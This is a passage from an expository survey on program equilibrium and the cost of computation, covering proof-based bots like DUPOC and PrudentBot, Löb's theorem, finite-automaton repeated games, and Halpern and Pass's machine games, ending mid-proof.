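Filan thinks that εGroundedFairBot's long chains of calls are wasteful, and Oesterheld agrees. He suggests that a clever compiler could avoid them. Two copies of εGroundedFairBot would call each other until one of them cooperates outright, so a compiler that detects this pairing can draw the depth of the chain directly from the right probability distribution, without making the calls. It then starts with the action at the bottom of the chain and applies each program's response in turn. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it can skip both steps, because the bottom program always cooperates and every program above it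 copies that action.

This replaces an average of 99 calls with one quick check, however small ε is. If the compiler doesn't recognise the opponent, it can run the program as usual, so an extra space or comment adds running time but doesn't cause defection. The shortcut would also reduce the number of defectors in the three-program mixture. If the check costs no more than one simulation, the average cost falls from about 34 calls to at most one.

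Filan suggests a version that compares texts first, cooperates if they match, and simulates the opponent only if they don't. Unlike CliqueBot, it doesn't punish a mismatch. This doesn't restore the pure equilibrium, because Alice can still submit CooperateBot and save the cost of the check. Filan's version would simulate CooperateBot and cooperate with it.

Bob's program can keep Alice from dropping the simulation only if it treats her differently when she does. Oesterheld mentions that εGroundedFairBot could begin by defecting against any program that never looks at its opponent's code, though he considers this a hack. CooperateBot would then get 0. But Alice could get around this by submitting a program that reads the first character of Bob's file, ignores it, and cooperates.

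## Searching for proofs under a budget

Two proof-based programs can play each other without starting a chain of nested calls. The standard example is DUPOC, which cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate with it. Barasz and colleagues call the version without a length limit FairBot, and Duclaux and colleagues call the limited version DupocBot.

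### Why two copies cooperate

Two copies of DUPOC cooperate if k is large enough. Most people expect them to defect, because each copy seems to need a proof that the other will find a proof that the first will find a proof, and so on, which would not fit in k characters. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, some 95% predicted defection.

Let P be the sentence "DUPOC cooperates with its copy". It follows from the code that if P has a proof of at most k characters, DUPOC will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. This doesn't yet prove P, because it doesn't establish that such a proof exists.

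Löb's theorem supplies the rest. If a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. For most sentences the system can't prove that premise, but for this one it can, because the premise follows from DUPOC's code. Leaving length limits aside, the argument goes as follows:

1. Construct a sentence S that states "if S is provable, then the copies cooperate". A sentence can refer to itself in this way for much the same reason that a program can contain its own text.
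2. Suppose S is provable. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S is provable. Together with what S states, this gives a proof that the copies cooperate.
3. DUPOC finds that proof, so the copies do cooperate.
4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if S is provable, the copies cooperate. That is exactly what S states, so they are a proof of S, and the copies cooperate.

The outcome depends on what the programs search for. CUPOD, the mirror image of DUPOC, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. By the same argument, two copies of CUPOD each find a proof that the other will defect, so both defect.

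The two programs don't have to be identical to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues show that FairBots still cooperate when they are written in different programming languages, and in many cases when they use different proof systems.

### How long the proof is

Löb's theorem doesn't bound the length of a proof, but DUPOC can't use a proof longer than k characters. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* proves a version that accounts for proof length. It yields a single proof, of fixed length N, that DUPOC cooperates with its copy for every k above a threshold. A couple more lines turn this into a proof for a particular k. Writing the number k takes about log₂ k binary digits, so the whole proof has at most about 2N + log₂ k characters, plus a constant.

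The budget therefore grows much faster than the proof. Suppose, for illustration, that the fixed part of the shortest proof is 10,000 characters long. With k = 5,000, DUPOC finds no proof and defects against its copy. The proof has about 10,015 characters with k = 20,000 and about 10,040 with k = 10¹², so it fits within both budgets.

The actual threshold is unknown, and Critch and colleagues list tracking exact proof lengths as an open problem. The threshold depends heavily on how much work it takes to verify a proof inside the proof system, as step 2 requires. Critch and colleagues assume that this work is proportional to the length of the proof. Duclaux and colleagues don't assume this for their system, but the bound they prove is a polynomial of degree 16. That is enough for the theorem, but it guarantees little about realistic budgets. Even if every constant in the bound were 1, (log₂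 k)^16 would stay below k only once k exceeded about 3 × 10³², though the true threshold may be far lower.

### Finding a proof and checking one

DUPOC's running time depends on whether it has to search for the proof or already has one to check. Critch and colleagues' code tries every possible string over a 100-character alphabet, so each extra character in the proof multiplies the search by 100. Checking an existing proof takes time proportional to its length. In the table, L is the length of the shortest proof, and checking takes ten steps per character.

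| Cost | How it grows | If L is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the shortest proof | a fixed part plus about log₂ k | 10,000 characters |
| Exhaustive search | about 100^L strings | up to 10^20,000 strings |
| Checking a known proof | in proportion to L | 100,000 steps |

At δ = 1 − 10⁻¹², a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives up on cooperation if it takes more than about 1.1 × 10¹² steps. At one step per string, that is enough to try all strings of up to six characters. No useful proof is that short, because in Duclaux and colleagues' system a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and the sentence that DUPOC tries to prove has 24 characters as Critch and colleagues write it. Trying all strings shorter than that would alone take about 3 × 10²⁹ years at a billion strings a second. DUPOC's owner would therefore do better using DefectBot than using DUPOC with exhaustive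 search.

However, the order of the search doesn't matter for the theorem. Critch and colleagues point out that if DUPOC tried the right proof first, both copies would finish in a tiny fraction of a second. A player could store the proof in the program. With the figures in the table, checking it would reduce the payoff by about 3 × 10⁻⁷, roughly ten times as much as comparing two files of 1,000 characters would.

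A stored proof helps only against opponents that it covers. Against DefectBot, no proof exists, so DUPOC still has to try every string of up to k characters before it defects. DUPOC never has to carry out this punishment if nobody deviates, but a player who expects occasional mistakes would want a quicker one. A program that checked only the stored proof, without searching further, would be fast against everyone, but it would cooperate only with the kinds of program its author had foreseen. Critch and colleagues describe the same trade-off between speed and tolerance for differently written code. They hope that heuristics from existing proof software can balance the two, and conjecture that two copies of DUPOC could then run on an ordinary computer.

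### Proofs compared with nested simulation

εGroundedFairBot's average of (1 − ε)/ε nested calls grows as its owner makes ε smaller. DUPOC has no such parameter, and its proof has the same length however cautious its owner is.

If each call takes 10,000 steps and checking the proof takes 100,000, simulation and proof checking take equally long at ε = 1/11. Simulation takes about ten times as long as checking the proof at ε = 0.01, and about a hundred times as long at ε = 0.001. If the program has to search exhaustively for a proof instead of checking a stored one, simulation is faster at any ε a player might consider.

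This explains a disagreement in the literature. Oesterheld argued that simulation is more efficient, while Critch and colleagues maintain that proofs can be. Simulation is more efficient than a blind search for proofs, but proofs can be more efficient if the search tries the self-referential proof early. The comparison also depends on how efficiently the simulator runs. Oesterheld's compiler skips the nested calls, which saves work in much the same way as storing a proof.

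### Computer-checked outcomes

Critch and colleagues left the proof system partly unspecified. Duclaux and colleagues, whose paper also simulates populations of programs, use Peano Arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, plus two symbols for the actions and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1. They measure a proof's length by the number of symbols in it. They wrote the theory in Lean, a language whose software checks every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. Twelve programs form 78 pairs, counting each program paired with its own copy, and Duclaux and colleagues settle the outcomes of 69. The other nine depend on an open question about proof lengths.

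Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. A later result shows that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates whenever they have the same budget. The proof system treats the two actions alike, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Swapping them in DUPOC's code gives CUPOD. The two programs must therefore play opposite actions, and since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, it must be the one that defects.

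The formalisation also corrects a mistake by Critch and colleagues about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect". They state that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that with a large enough budget it defects against every program. A proof of the quoted sentence would make the program defect, so "I cooperate" would be false and the whole sentence true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists. The program then acts just as DefectBot does, but its owner also pays for the proof search.

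The budgets in this work limit the length of proofs but don't affect payoffs. Duclaux and colleagues prove what the searches would find rather than running them, which would be impractical. Their results show which action each program plays, but not whether its owner would pay for the computation.

### Dropping the search

Even with a stored proof, a pair of DUPOCs fails the test for cheaper programs, because a player who switches to CooperateBot still gets a payoff of 3 and saves a very small amount of running time.

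DUPOC cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, so it can defect against a cooperator whose code is hard to analyse. This doesn't give a player a reason to keep the proof search, because no cooperator is easier to analyse than CooperateBot.

Weakening the condition doesn't help either. Critch and colleagues define CIMCIC, a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate". Two copies of CIMCIC cooperate with each other, as do CIMCIC and DUPOC. But CooperateBot always cooperates, so CIMCIC can prove the statement about it and cooperates with it too.

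### PrudentBot and its cheaper replacements

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that takes advantage of CooperateBot. They argue that many things in the world behave like CooperateBot without deserving anything in return, and give the example of a cold virus that "chooses" not to make its host sicker. Their program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if its opponent passes two tests:

- PrudentBot can prove that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
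- PrudentBot can prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

CooperateBot fails the second test. Barasz and colleagues prove that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, cooperates with FairBot and with a copy of itself, and never cooperates with a program that defects against it. They also show that PrudentBot needs a third program as a probe, because a program that bases its choice only on what it can prove about the opponent's action towards itself can't cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot.

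Suppose Alice and Bob both submit PrudentBot. If Alice switches to CooperateBot, Bob's program defects and she gets 0, so the simplest shortcut no longer works. But others do:

| Alice's program | Cooperates with PrudentBot | Defects against DefectBot | Work against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | yes | yes | two proof searches |
| FairBot | yes | yes | one proof search |
| One-character program | yes | yes | reads one character |
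| CooperateBot | yes | no | none |

Alice can first switch to FairBot, which passes both tests and needs only one search. The one-character program isn't in the literature, but its behaviour is easy to verify. Alice picks a position where the texts of PrudentBot and DefectBot differ. Her program reads the opponent's character at that position, defects if it matches DefectBot's, and cooperates otherwise. PrudentBot can prove both facts it needs by tracing this short computation, so it cooperates with her program.

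Alice can't do better than this. A program that passes both tests has to act differently against PrudentBot and DefectBot, so it has to read at least one character. She also can't get 4, because PrudentBot never cooperates with a defector.

But Bob now has no reason to keep PrudentBot. He can get 4 by submitting a constant program that defects and has the character Alice's program accepts in the position it reads, for example in a comment. Alice's best reply to a constant defector is DefectBot, so both players end up defecting. PrudentBot therefore can't be part of any pure equilibrium if reading a character costs something, but not so much that Alice would rather defect. Adding more probes would make little difference if Alice knows what they are, because her program could recognise each by a few characters.

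Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBots could drive CooperateBots out of a population, and they ask what would happen if payoffs included the cost of PrudentBot's extra search. If players can choose only among CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and PrudentBot, the pairings above give an answer. Let each proof search cost 0.03, and suppose the budgets are large enough for the programs to treat each other as Barasz and colleagues describe. There is then an equilibrium in which 96% of players submit DUPOC, 3% CooperateBot and 1% PrudentBot:

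- CooperateBot gets 3 from everyone except the PrudentBots, for an average of 2.97.
- DUPOC gets 3 from everyone and pays for one search, which also leaves 2.97.
- PrudentBot pays 0.06 for two searches but gets 4 from the CooperateBots, so it also ends up with 2.97.
- DefectBot would get only 1.09.

PrudentBot doesn't drive out CooperateBot here, because its second search raises its net payoff only if there are CooperateBots to exploit. The one-character program would also break this equilibrium, since all three programs cooperate with it and it would earn almost 3.

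### Proving that a search failed

PrudentBot's second test causes a further problem when proofs have a length limit. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot's search fails. Peano Arithmetic can't prove this. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof that the search fails would show that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which it can't prove about itself. Barasz and colleagues therefore let PrudentBot run the second test in a stronger system, Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

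A stronger proof system doesn't solve the problem of length. Duclaux and colleagues show that a search can fail without there being a proof, within the same budget, that it fails. Suppose a program searches for a proof of at most k characters that it will defect against its own copy, and cooperates if it finds one but defects otherwise. If such a proof existed, the program would cooperate and the proof would be wrong, so a sound system has no such proof. The search therefore fails and the program defects, which means that the statement "the program defects against its own copy" is true but has no proof of k characters or fewer.

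No one yet knows how much longer such proofs must be in general. Duclaux and colleagues show that bounded PrudentBot's cooperation with DUPOC, and with its own copy, depends on this extra length. If the required proofs don't fit within the budget, two bounded PrudentBots defect against each other.

The one-character program avoids this difficulty because its defection against DefectBot doesn't depend on a failed search. A bounded PrudentBot with a moderate budget would cooperate with this program regardless of the answer to the open question. So if two PrudentBots defect against each other, Alice can raise her payoff from 1 to 3 by switching to the one-character program, even when computing is free.

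### Requiring an opponent that nobody can exploit

Barasz and colleagues suggest studying a stricter program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent never cooperates with a defector. The one-character program fails the second condition.

Suppose Bob submits this stricter program, and Alice submits one that cooperates only with the exact text of Bob's. Only Bob's program could exploit Alice's, so Alice's meets his second condition if Bob's cooperates with it. A proof that Bob's program cooperates would therefore make it cooperate, and by Löb's theorem that proof exists. Both programs cooperate, although Alice's does no proof search.

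Alice's program would defect against any text other than Bob's current one, so Bob keeps his proof search as long as it stays within about 10¹² steps, which a stored proof easily does. Alice has to read enough of Bob's text to be certain of his action, so if comparing texts is the fastest way to do that, the pair is an equilibrium. But Bob keeps the proof search only because Alice's program compares texts, and her program would defect if he added a comment to his file.

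## What games between finite automata show about costly conditions

Economists studied models that penalized conditional behaviour long before program equilibrium had a name. In these models, players meet repeatedly, so each can respond to what the other did in earlier rounds. The players submit simple machines to play for them, and the penalty is for memory instead of running time.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Alice and Bob play the game with payoffs 3, 1, 4 and 0 infinitely many times. Each wants a high average payoff per round, although in some versions later rounds count slightly less. If using memory doesn't lower their payoffs, they can sustain any feasible averages of at least 1 each. They cycle through actions that produce the target averages, and if one departs from the cycle, the other defects forever.

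### Machines with a few states

A finite automaton has a limited number of states and starts in one of them. Each state specifies an action. After every round, a transition rule determines the next state based on the current state and the opponent's latest action. The current state is the machine's only record of the past.

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's last action. Grim trigger cooperates until the opponent defects once, then defects forever. Both need two states, C for cooperating and D for defecting. The table also includes a machine that begins by defecting, labelled "threat-first" here.

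| Machine | Starts in | Next state from C if the opponent cooperates / defects | Next state from D if the opponent cooperates / defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C | C / D | C / D |
| Grim trigger | C | C / D | D / D |
| Threat-first | D | C / D | D / C |

Some strategies need unlimited memory, such as cooperating once between ever longer runs of defection. But *Complexity Considerations*, a chapter of Rubinstein's textbook *Modeling Bounded Rationality* (1998), shows that restricting players to finite automata doesn't shrink the set of payoffs in the folk theorem. The set shrinks only when players also care about the number of states in their automata.

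### Why tit-for-tat fails

Suppose Alice and Bob both submit tit-for-tat. They cooperate in every round, so neither machine ever enters state D. Under Rubinstein's tie-break, Alice prefers the smaller of two machines that earn the same, so she deletes D. Her new one-state machine always cooperates and still earns 3 per round. Bob would then do better by always defecting. Two grim triggers fail to be an equilibrium for the same reason. Deleting the unused state is the automaton version of dropping the check.

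Two threat-first machines do better. Both defect in the first round, which moves both to state C, and they cooperate from then on. If Alice deletes state D, her machine always cooperates. Bob's machine stays in D as long as hers cooperates, so she gets 0 in every round. If she deletes state C instead, her machine always defects and her payoff alternates between 1 and 4, an average of 2.5.

A larger machine doesn't help her either. If she defects once during the cooperative phase, she gets 4 and then 1 instead of 3 and 3, which is worse unless she values the next round less than half as much as the current one. The equilibrium also survives a real fee per state. If the players are patient, each keeps the second state as long as it costs less than 0.5 per round.

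The opening round reduces each player's payoff by 2, once. But each machine now cooperates only after the other has shown that it can defect, so the punishment state is no longer unused.

### Punishing with states that stay in use

The threat-first equilibrium requires players to keep the machine they started with. In his 1986 paper, Rubinstein lets them replace it during play. After the first round, Alice has no use for state D and switches to a machine that always cooperates, so the equilibrium fails. In his solution concept, semi-perfect equilibrium, neither player wants a different machine at any point in the game. A machine in such an equilibrium can contain only states that it keeps returning to. Rubinstein compares this to the way people let institutions and abilities decay when they don't use them regularly.

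Players can still punish each other if the punishment uses a state they need anyway. Suppose Alice and Bob take turns giving. Each player's machine has a giving state, in which it cooperates, and a receiving state, in which it defects. After giving, the machine always moves to the receiving state and stays there, defecting, until the opponent cooperates. If the two machines start in opposite states, each player's payoff alternates between 0 and 4, for an average of 2.

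If Bob stops giving, Alice's machine stays in its receiving state and he gets 1 per round. If he drops a state and always cooperates, he alternates between getting 0 and 3, for an average of 1.5. He therefore keeps both states.

Rubinstein proves that steady mutual cooperation isn't possible under this concept. The players either get 1 each or get averages that are both above 1 and add up to 4. A cycle of mutual cooperation and mutual defection fails because Alice can gain by defecting in the cooperative round where her total payoff is furthest ahead of what her long-run average would have given her by then. Bob's machine can only move to another point in the cycle, because it has no other states. From there back to the same round, Alice earns at least her long-run average per round, and her defection adds 1. She can repeat this forever and raise her average.

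### Matched actions

Rubinstein and Abreu (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, return to players who choose a machine once. This allows an introductory phase in which the machines display their threats. They derive strong conditions on any pair of machines in equilibrium:

- Both machines have the same number of states. To respond as well as possible to a machine with m states, a player only has to keep track of which state it is in, and m states are enough for that.
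- Each machine uses all its states. It passes through the introductory states once and through each state of the cycle once per cycle.
- The actions match. If Alice takes the same action in two rounds, Bob also takes the same action in both.

*Complexity Considerations* explains the third condition with two paratroopers. One has to jump after counting to 100 and the other after counting to 101. The second can jump right after the first instead of counting. Similarly, if Bob's action differs between two rounds in which Alice does the same thing, she can use one state for both and let his action determine what she does next.

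In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players can therefore combine mutual cooperation with mutual defection, or they can take turns being the only one to cooperate, but they can't mix the two patterns. The possible average payoffs lie on two line segments, one from (1, 1) to (3, 3) and the other from (1, 3) to (3, 1). If players don't care how much memory they use, the possible payoffs fill a quadrilateral with corners at (1, 1), (1, 3⅔), (3, 3) and (3⅔, 1). Rubinstein and Abreu call the change a "striking discontinuity", since it happens even if players care about memory only to break ties.

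One of the lost outcomes is the unequal split from earlier sections, in which Alice cooperates 60% of the time and Bob always does. In the repeated game, Alice could cooperate for three rounds and defect for two, then start again. She would average 3.4 and Bob 1.8. Bob's machine needs five states to count the rounds, so that it can punish a third defection. But all five states cooperate, so he can replace them with a single state that cooperates whatever Alice does and still get 1.8. Alice would then defect in every round.

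Adding an introductory phase doesn't make this outcome an equilibrium, because Bob can keep the states for that phase and still merge the other five. In any equilibrium where Bob gets 1.8, Alice gets at most 2.2, which she can reach by taking turns with him.

### Paying to watch the opponent

A player can also simplify a machine without removing states. The threat-first machine has four transitions, because each of its two states leads to a different state depending on what the opponent does. Alice could instead defect once and then always cooperate, whatever Bob does. This machine also has two states but only two transitions, and it earns the same against Bob's threat-first machine.

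Banks and Sundaram (1990), in *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity*, study players who care about this difference. Chen explains that their measure of complexity reflects how much monitoring of the opponent a strategy requires. *Complexity Considerations* presents a version in which players care first about their payoff, then about the number of states, and last about the number of transitions. The only equilibria left are sequences of one-round Nash equilibria, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players defect in every round.

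The argument starts from the result that each machine passes through its states in a fixed order. One transition per state is enough to reproduce that order, so a player removes all the others. The machine then plays a fixed list of actions. Bob can't change Alice's list, so his best reply is to choose the action with the highest payoff for him in each round. The same is true for Alice, so the actions in each round must form a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game.

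Taking turns giving also fails, because a player can replace the machine described above, which has three transitions, with a fixed list that alternates between cooperating and defecting and needs only two. But players can still take turns in the game where Alice and Bob prefer different meeting places. If they go to her place in odd rounds and his in even rounds, each averages 1.5, and neither has to watch the other because meeting at either place is a Nash equilibrium of a single round.

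The charge for transitions is the one most like a price on running time, because both make players pay for checks that always give the same result. Charging for transitions also leads to the same outcome as with programs that respond only to their opponent's action.

The result depends on which machine's complexity counts against a player. In *Nash equilibrium when players account for the complexity of their forecasts* (Eliaz, 2003), the complexity of the opponent's machine, as the player forecasts it, counts against the player, but the complexity of the player's own machine does not. Eliaz gives the example of an intelligence officer whose report passes through many hands before it reaches the chief of staff. "They cooperate unless we defect" could easily turn into "they always cooperate", so the officer prefers the simplest report that still leads to the best response.

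In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means that either both players always cooperate or both always defect. Cooperation can survive because each player's forecast of the other has to include the threat of punishment. If Alice forgot that Bob's grim trigger punishes defection, she would defect and end up worse off.

In the game of chicken, a player does best by cooperating with someone who always defects. A forecast that the opponent always defects therefore leads to the same cooperation as a forecast that describes a grim trigger, and it is simpler. The simpler forecast leaves out the threat, and Eliaz finds that the only remaining equilibria are sequences of one-round Nash equilibria.

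### Hiding which states are in use

Hernández and Solan recover the outcomes that Rubinstein and Abreu's result rules out. They subtract a small amount c from a player's payoff for each state in the player's machine, and they let players choose their machines at random. The deduction alone doesn't recover these outcomes, because a player who knows the opponent's exact machine never needs a larger one to respond to it. When players can also randomize, every feasible pair of payoffs above the players' floors becomes possible as c approaches 0.

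Their example gives Alice 7/6 and Bob 19/6. The players repeat a cycle of six rounds, with one round of mutual defection, two of mutual cooperation, and three in which Alice cooperates and Bob defects. This pair of payoffs isn't on either of the two line segments. To sustain it, the machines go through three phases, whose length depends on a number k:

1. Both defect for k³ rounds.
2. Both cooperate for k rounds and defect for k rounds. They do this k times, then cooperate for another k + 1 rounds.
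3. They repeat the six-round cycle forever.

In an earlier version of the paper, Hernández and Solan compare this to two strangers who exchange threats, make small talk for a long time, and then get down to business.

Because of the small talk, Alice wouldn't save any states if she stopped counting during the business phase. Her machine needs a separate state for each round of the first two phases, and it reuses some of these states for the six-round cycle.

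But three of the reused states have to accept either action from Bob. If he knew which ones, he could time his defections to exploit them. Alice prevents this by choosing at random among k/4 machines that reuse different states. If Bob guesses wrong, her machine returns to its starting state and defects for k³ rounds. His machine needs about k³ more states to get through each punishment and try again.

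The fee c must be high enough to stop Bob from building a machine that searches for the reused states, which by Hernández and Solan's bounds means above 12/k⁴. It must also be low enough that the players don't prefer a much smaller machine. Alice gets only 1/6 more than her floor, so c must stay below about 1/(24k³). Both conditions can hold only if k is above 288.

At k = 300, each machine has about 27 million states, and c must lie between 1.48 and 1.54 billionths. Alice's machine then lowers her payoff by about 0.04. Bob would need at least two billion states to exploit all 75 versions of it. Those states would lower his payoff by about 3, while exploiting her could raise it by at most 0.83. Hernández and Solan themselves call such machines "outrageously large".

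This doesn't contradict Rubinstein and Abreu, because under their tie-break the size of the machine wouldn't deter Bob from searching. If Alice chose a single machine instead of randomising, he wouldn't need to search. Hernández and Solan use different machines for each fee, with larger machines for lower fees. For any one pair, a low enough fee can make the search worthwhile.

Fortnow's programs, by contrast, stay in equilibrium as the price of running time falls. Because the two cases differ, an analyst who finds that an equilibrium survives one small price still has to check whether it survives a smaller one.

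Rubinstein and Abreu questioned the use of random machines because randomising is itself a complicated operation. Hernández and Solan answer with the example of a company that trains sales staff. The company can make elaborate plans even if each employee follows simple rules. A salesperson also meets buyers from different firms, and the variety in the buyers' training has the same effect as a random choice. This answer works for programs too, since whoever submits a program can choose it at random even if the program is simple.

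The construction covers only two players. With three, Alice might need a different action to punish each of the other two, and Hernández and Solan don't know how to keep all those punishments in use.

### Seeing actions and seeing code

Tit-for-tat and a machine that always cooperates act identically as long as both players cooperate. An ordinary automaton receives only its opponent's past actions, so it can't punish a player just for deleting an unused threat. It can only withhold cooperation until the other machine has demonstrated the threat. In a later model by Vartiainen, automata read each other's code.

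*Complexity Considerations* gives an example in which even a small change in what players observe is decisive. Alice decides in each round whether to trust Bob:

| | Bob is honest | Bob cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts him | 3, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Alice walks out | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

Suppose Alice learns what Bob had planned even in rounds when she walks out. If the players are patient and care about memory only to break ties, they can sustain trust in any proportion of the rounds. In the remaining rounds, Alice walks out and Bob plans to cheat. Bob can't drop this plan, because Alice's machine would detect the change.

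Suppose Alice learns Bob's choice only when she trusts him. In any equilibrium with some trust, Bob could then use a single state that is always honest, because Alice wouldn't see what he planned to do in the other rounds. Alice would respond with a single state that always trusts him, and Bob would then do better by always cheating. So in the only equilibrium, Alice walks out in every round.

In a program game, the players' programs can inspect even code that never runs. Like the grim trigger's state D, CliqueBot's instruction to defect against strangers is never used in equilibrium, but Alice can't delete it without changing the text that the other player's program checks. Text comparison therefore protects an unused threat even if using memory lowers the players' payoffs. It also doesn't need an opening round of defection, which matters when the players play the game only once.

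Access to code would also undo Hernández and Solan's construction. Alice chooses her machine at random before play begins, so if Bob's machine could read hers, it could find the reused states without searching for them through repeated punishments.

Programs that look for a demonstration instead of an exact text have the same weakness as the threat-first machine. A machine that defects once and then always cooperates satisfies the threat-first machine, even though that machine couldn't punish anyone later. Similarly, a program that reads a single character can satisfy PrudentBot.

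## Checking that an equilibrium exists at all

John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. When computation has a price, an equilibrium may not exist. The Prisoner's Dilemma still has one, because two DefectBots are in equilibrium at any price. Constant programs also form an equilibrium in any other game that has non-negative payoffs and an equilibrium without randomisation. An analyst has to check existence for games that lack such an equilibrium, such as matching pennies, and for many games with infinitely many actions.

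### Machine games

In Halpern and Pass's machine games, each player chooses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a program. The machine reads the player's private information, called a type, and possibly some random bits, then outputs an action. A complexity function assigns a number to each machine and input, such as the number of steps the machine takes. Each player's payoff depends on everyone's types, actions and complexities.

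Halpern and Pass's first example has only one player, who sees a random odd number of n binary digits and says whether it is prime. A correct answer wins $2 and a wrong one loses $1,000. The player can also decline to answer and take $1. If computing is free, the only equilibrium is to work out the answer, however long the number is. If computing costs money, the player takes the safe dollar once testing the number costs more than $1. (Above about 2,900 digits, it is better still to answer "not prime" without looking, because fewer than one in 1,002 odd numbers of that size is prime.)

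Here, unlike in ordinary games, a strategy that is best overall need not be best for each type that can occur. If the number happens to be prime, the best machine says "prime" immediately and collects $2. But the player can't tell when to use that machine without running the test.

### Rock-paper-scissors with costly randomising

In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move a third of the time. Halpern and Pass charge 1 for a machine that always makes the same move and 2 for one that randomises. Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, use an arbitrary extra charge ε > 0 for randomising. In both versions no equilibrium exists:

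- Suppose Alice's machine randomises. Its average payoff before charges is a weighted average of what rock, paper and scissors would each earn against Bob's machine. At least one of the three earns no less than that average. Alice can always play that move and save the charge, so a machine that randomises is never her best choice. The same is true for Bob.
- If neither machine randomises, at least one player isn't winning and could win by switching moves.

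Both papers instead have Alice reply to Bob's most likely move, which isn't always her best choice. If Bob plays rock 40% of the time, scissors 35% and paper 25%, then paper, which beats rock, earns her 0.05 on average, but rock earns her 0.10. The averaging argument above avoids this problem.

With a small charge, the players can still come close to an equilibrium. If both randomise evenly, each could gain only ε by switching to a fixed move.

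An equilibrium can fail to exist even if random bits are free. Suppose the first 10,000 steps are free and later steps are charged for. A machine that tosses fair coins for a limited time can produce only probabilities that are whole multiples of some 1/2ᵗ, so it can't produce the 1/3 that rock-paper-scissors requires. It could toss two coins, assign a move to each of three results, and toss again on the fourth. But it would then have a small chance of running past the free steps, and the player would do better with a fixed move, which avoids the charge. If the machine instead stops after 10,000 tosses and plays rock, the error is only about one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. So there is no exact equilibrium, but the difference would hardly matter to the players.

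Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium does exist if there are finitely many types and finitely many deterministic machines, and if players can choose among the machines at random, with a deduction from their payoff for the computation of the machine they draw but none for the random choice itself. Each machine is then one action in an ordinary finite game whose payoffs include that deduction, and Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium of that game. If the payoffs and type probabilities are computable, at least one equilibrium uses computable probabilities, so a machine can carry out the random choice.

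The same argument covers program games in which players choose from a finite list of deterministic programs. Fortnow's players choose programs at random without penalty, and only the program they submit uses running time. An equilibrium therefore exists if the player randomizes before submitting, but it may not exist if the program has to spend steps on randomizing.

A finite list doesn't guarantee an equilibrium. In *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2015) let two machines play matching pennies and then use their remaining steps to print characters, with a bonus for printing more. A random bit takes at least one step, so a machine that randomises has less time to print. So neither player randomises, and matching pennies has no equilibrium without randomising.

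### Cooperation because counting costs something

A price on running time can also create an equilibrium. Without one, players in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known number of rounds always defect in equilibrium. Both defect in the last round because nothing follows it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Yet people often cooperate in experiments.

Halpern and Pass explain this using a game in which using memory lowers a player's payoff. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 per round, mutual defection gives each −3, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets −5. Payoffs in round m are multiplied by δᵐ, so δ here discounts later rounds rather than computing steps. A machine receives the opponent's last move as input, so tit-for-tat needs no memory.

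The best reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2δᴺ. But this requires counting rounds, which takes memory. Two tit-for-tat machines are in equilibrium if memory costs at least 2δᴺ, δ is above 0.5 and there are more than two rounds. With δ = 0.99, memory has to cost at least 0.73 in a game of 100 rounds, but only 0.013 in a game of 500. If only one player pays for memory, the other counts rounds and defects in the last one, but both still cooperate until then.

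This result depends heavily on which parts of a computation reduce a player's payoff. In Rubinstein's model, tit-for-tat has two states and each state lowers the payoff, so a player does better by deleting the one that punishes. Halpern and Pass count tit-for-tat as a single state because the machine reads the opponent's last move from its input and doesn't have to remember it. If reading that input also lowered the payoff, a machine that always cooperates would do better and the equilibrium would fail. Halpern and Pass suggest testing their explanation by showing players a counter of the remaining rounds. If people then defect more at the end, remembering the round was probably a burden for them.

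### Uniform equilibrium

Fortnow and Santhanam study what happens as discounting becomes very light, in games where programs can't read each other's code. Each program receives its owner's discount rate as an input, so it can run longer when delay reduces the owner's payoff less.

Let u_A(M, N) be Alice's discounted payoff when she submits M and Bob submits N. The pair is a uniform equilibrium if, for every other program M′ that Alice could submit,

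lim inf (u_A(M, N) − u_A(M′, N)) ≥ 0 as both players' δ approaches 1,

and the same holds for Bob. In words, whatever a player could gain by switching to any one other program shrinks to nothing as computing gets cheaper. At a particular δ, a player may still gain a little by switching, so this is a weaker requirement than Fortnow's exact equilibrium between programs that read code.

Fortnow and Santhanam prove that a uniform equilibrium exists in every two-player game with bounded, computable payoffs, even if each player has infinitely many actions to choose from, as long as they can be listed one after another. The proof has two main steps:

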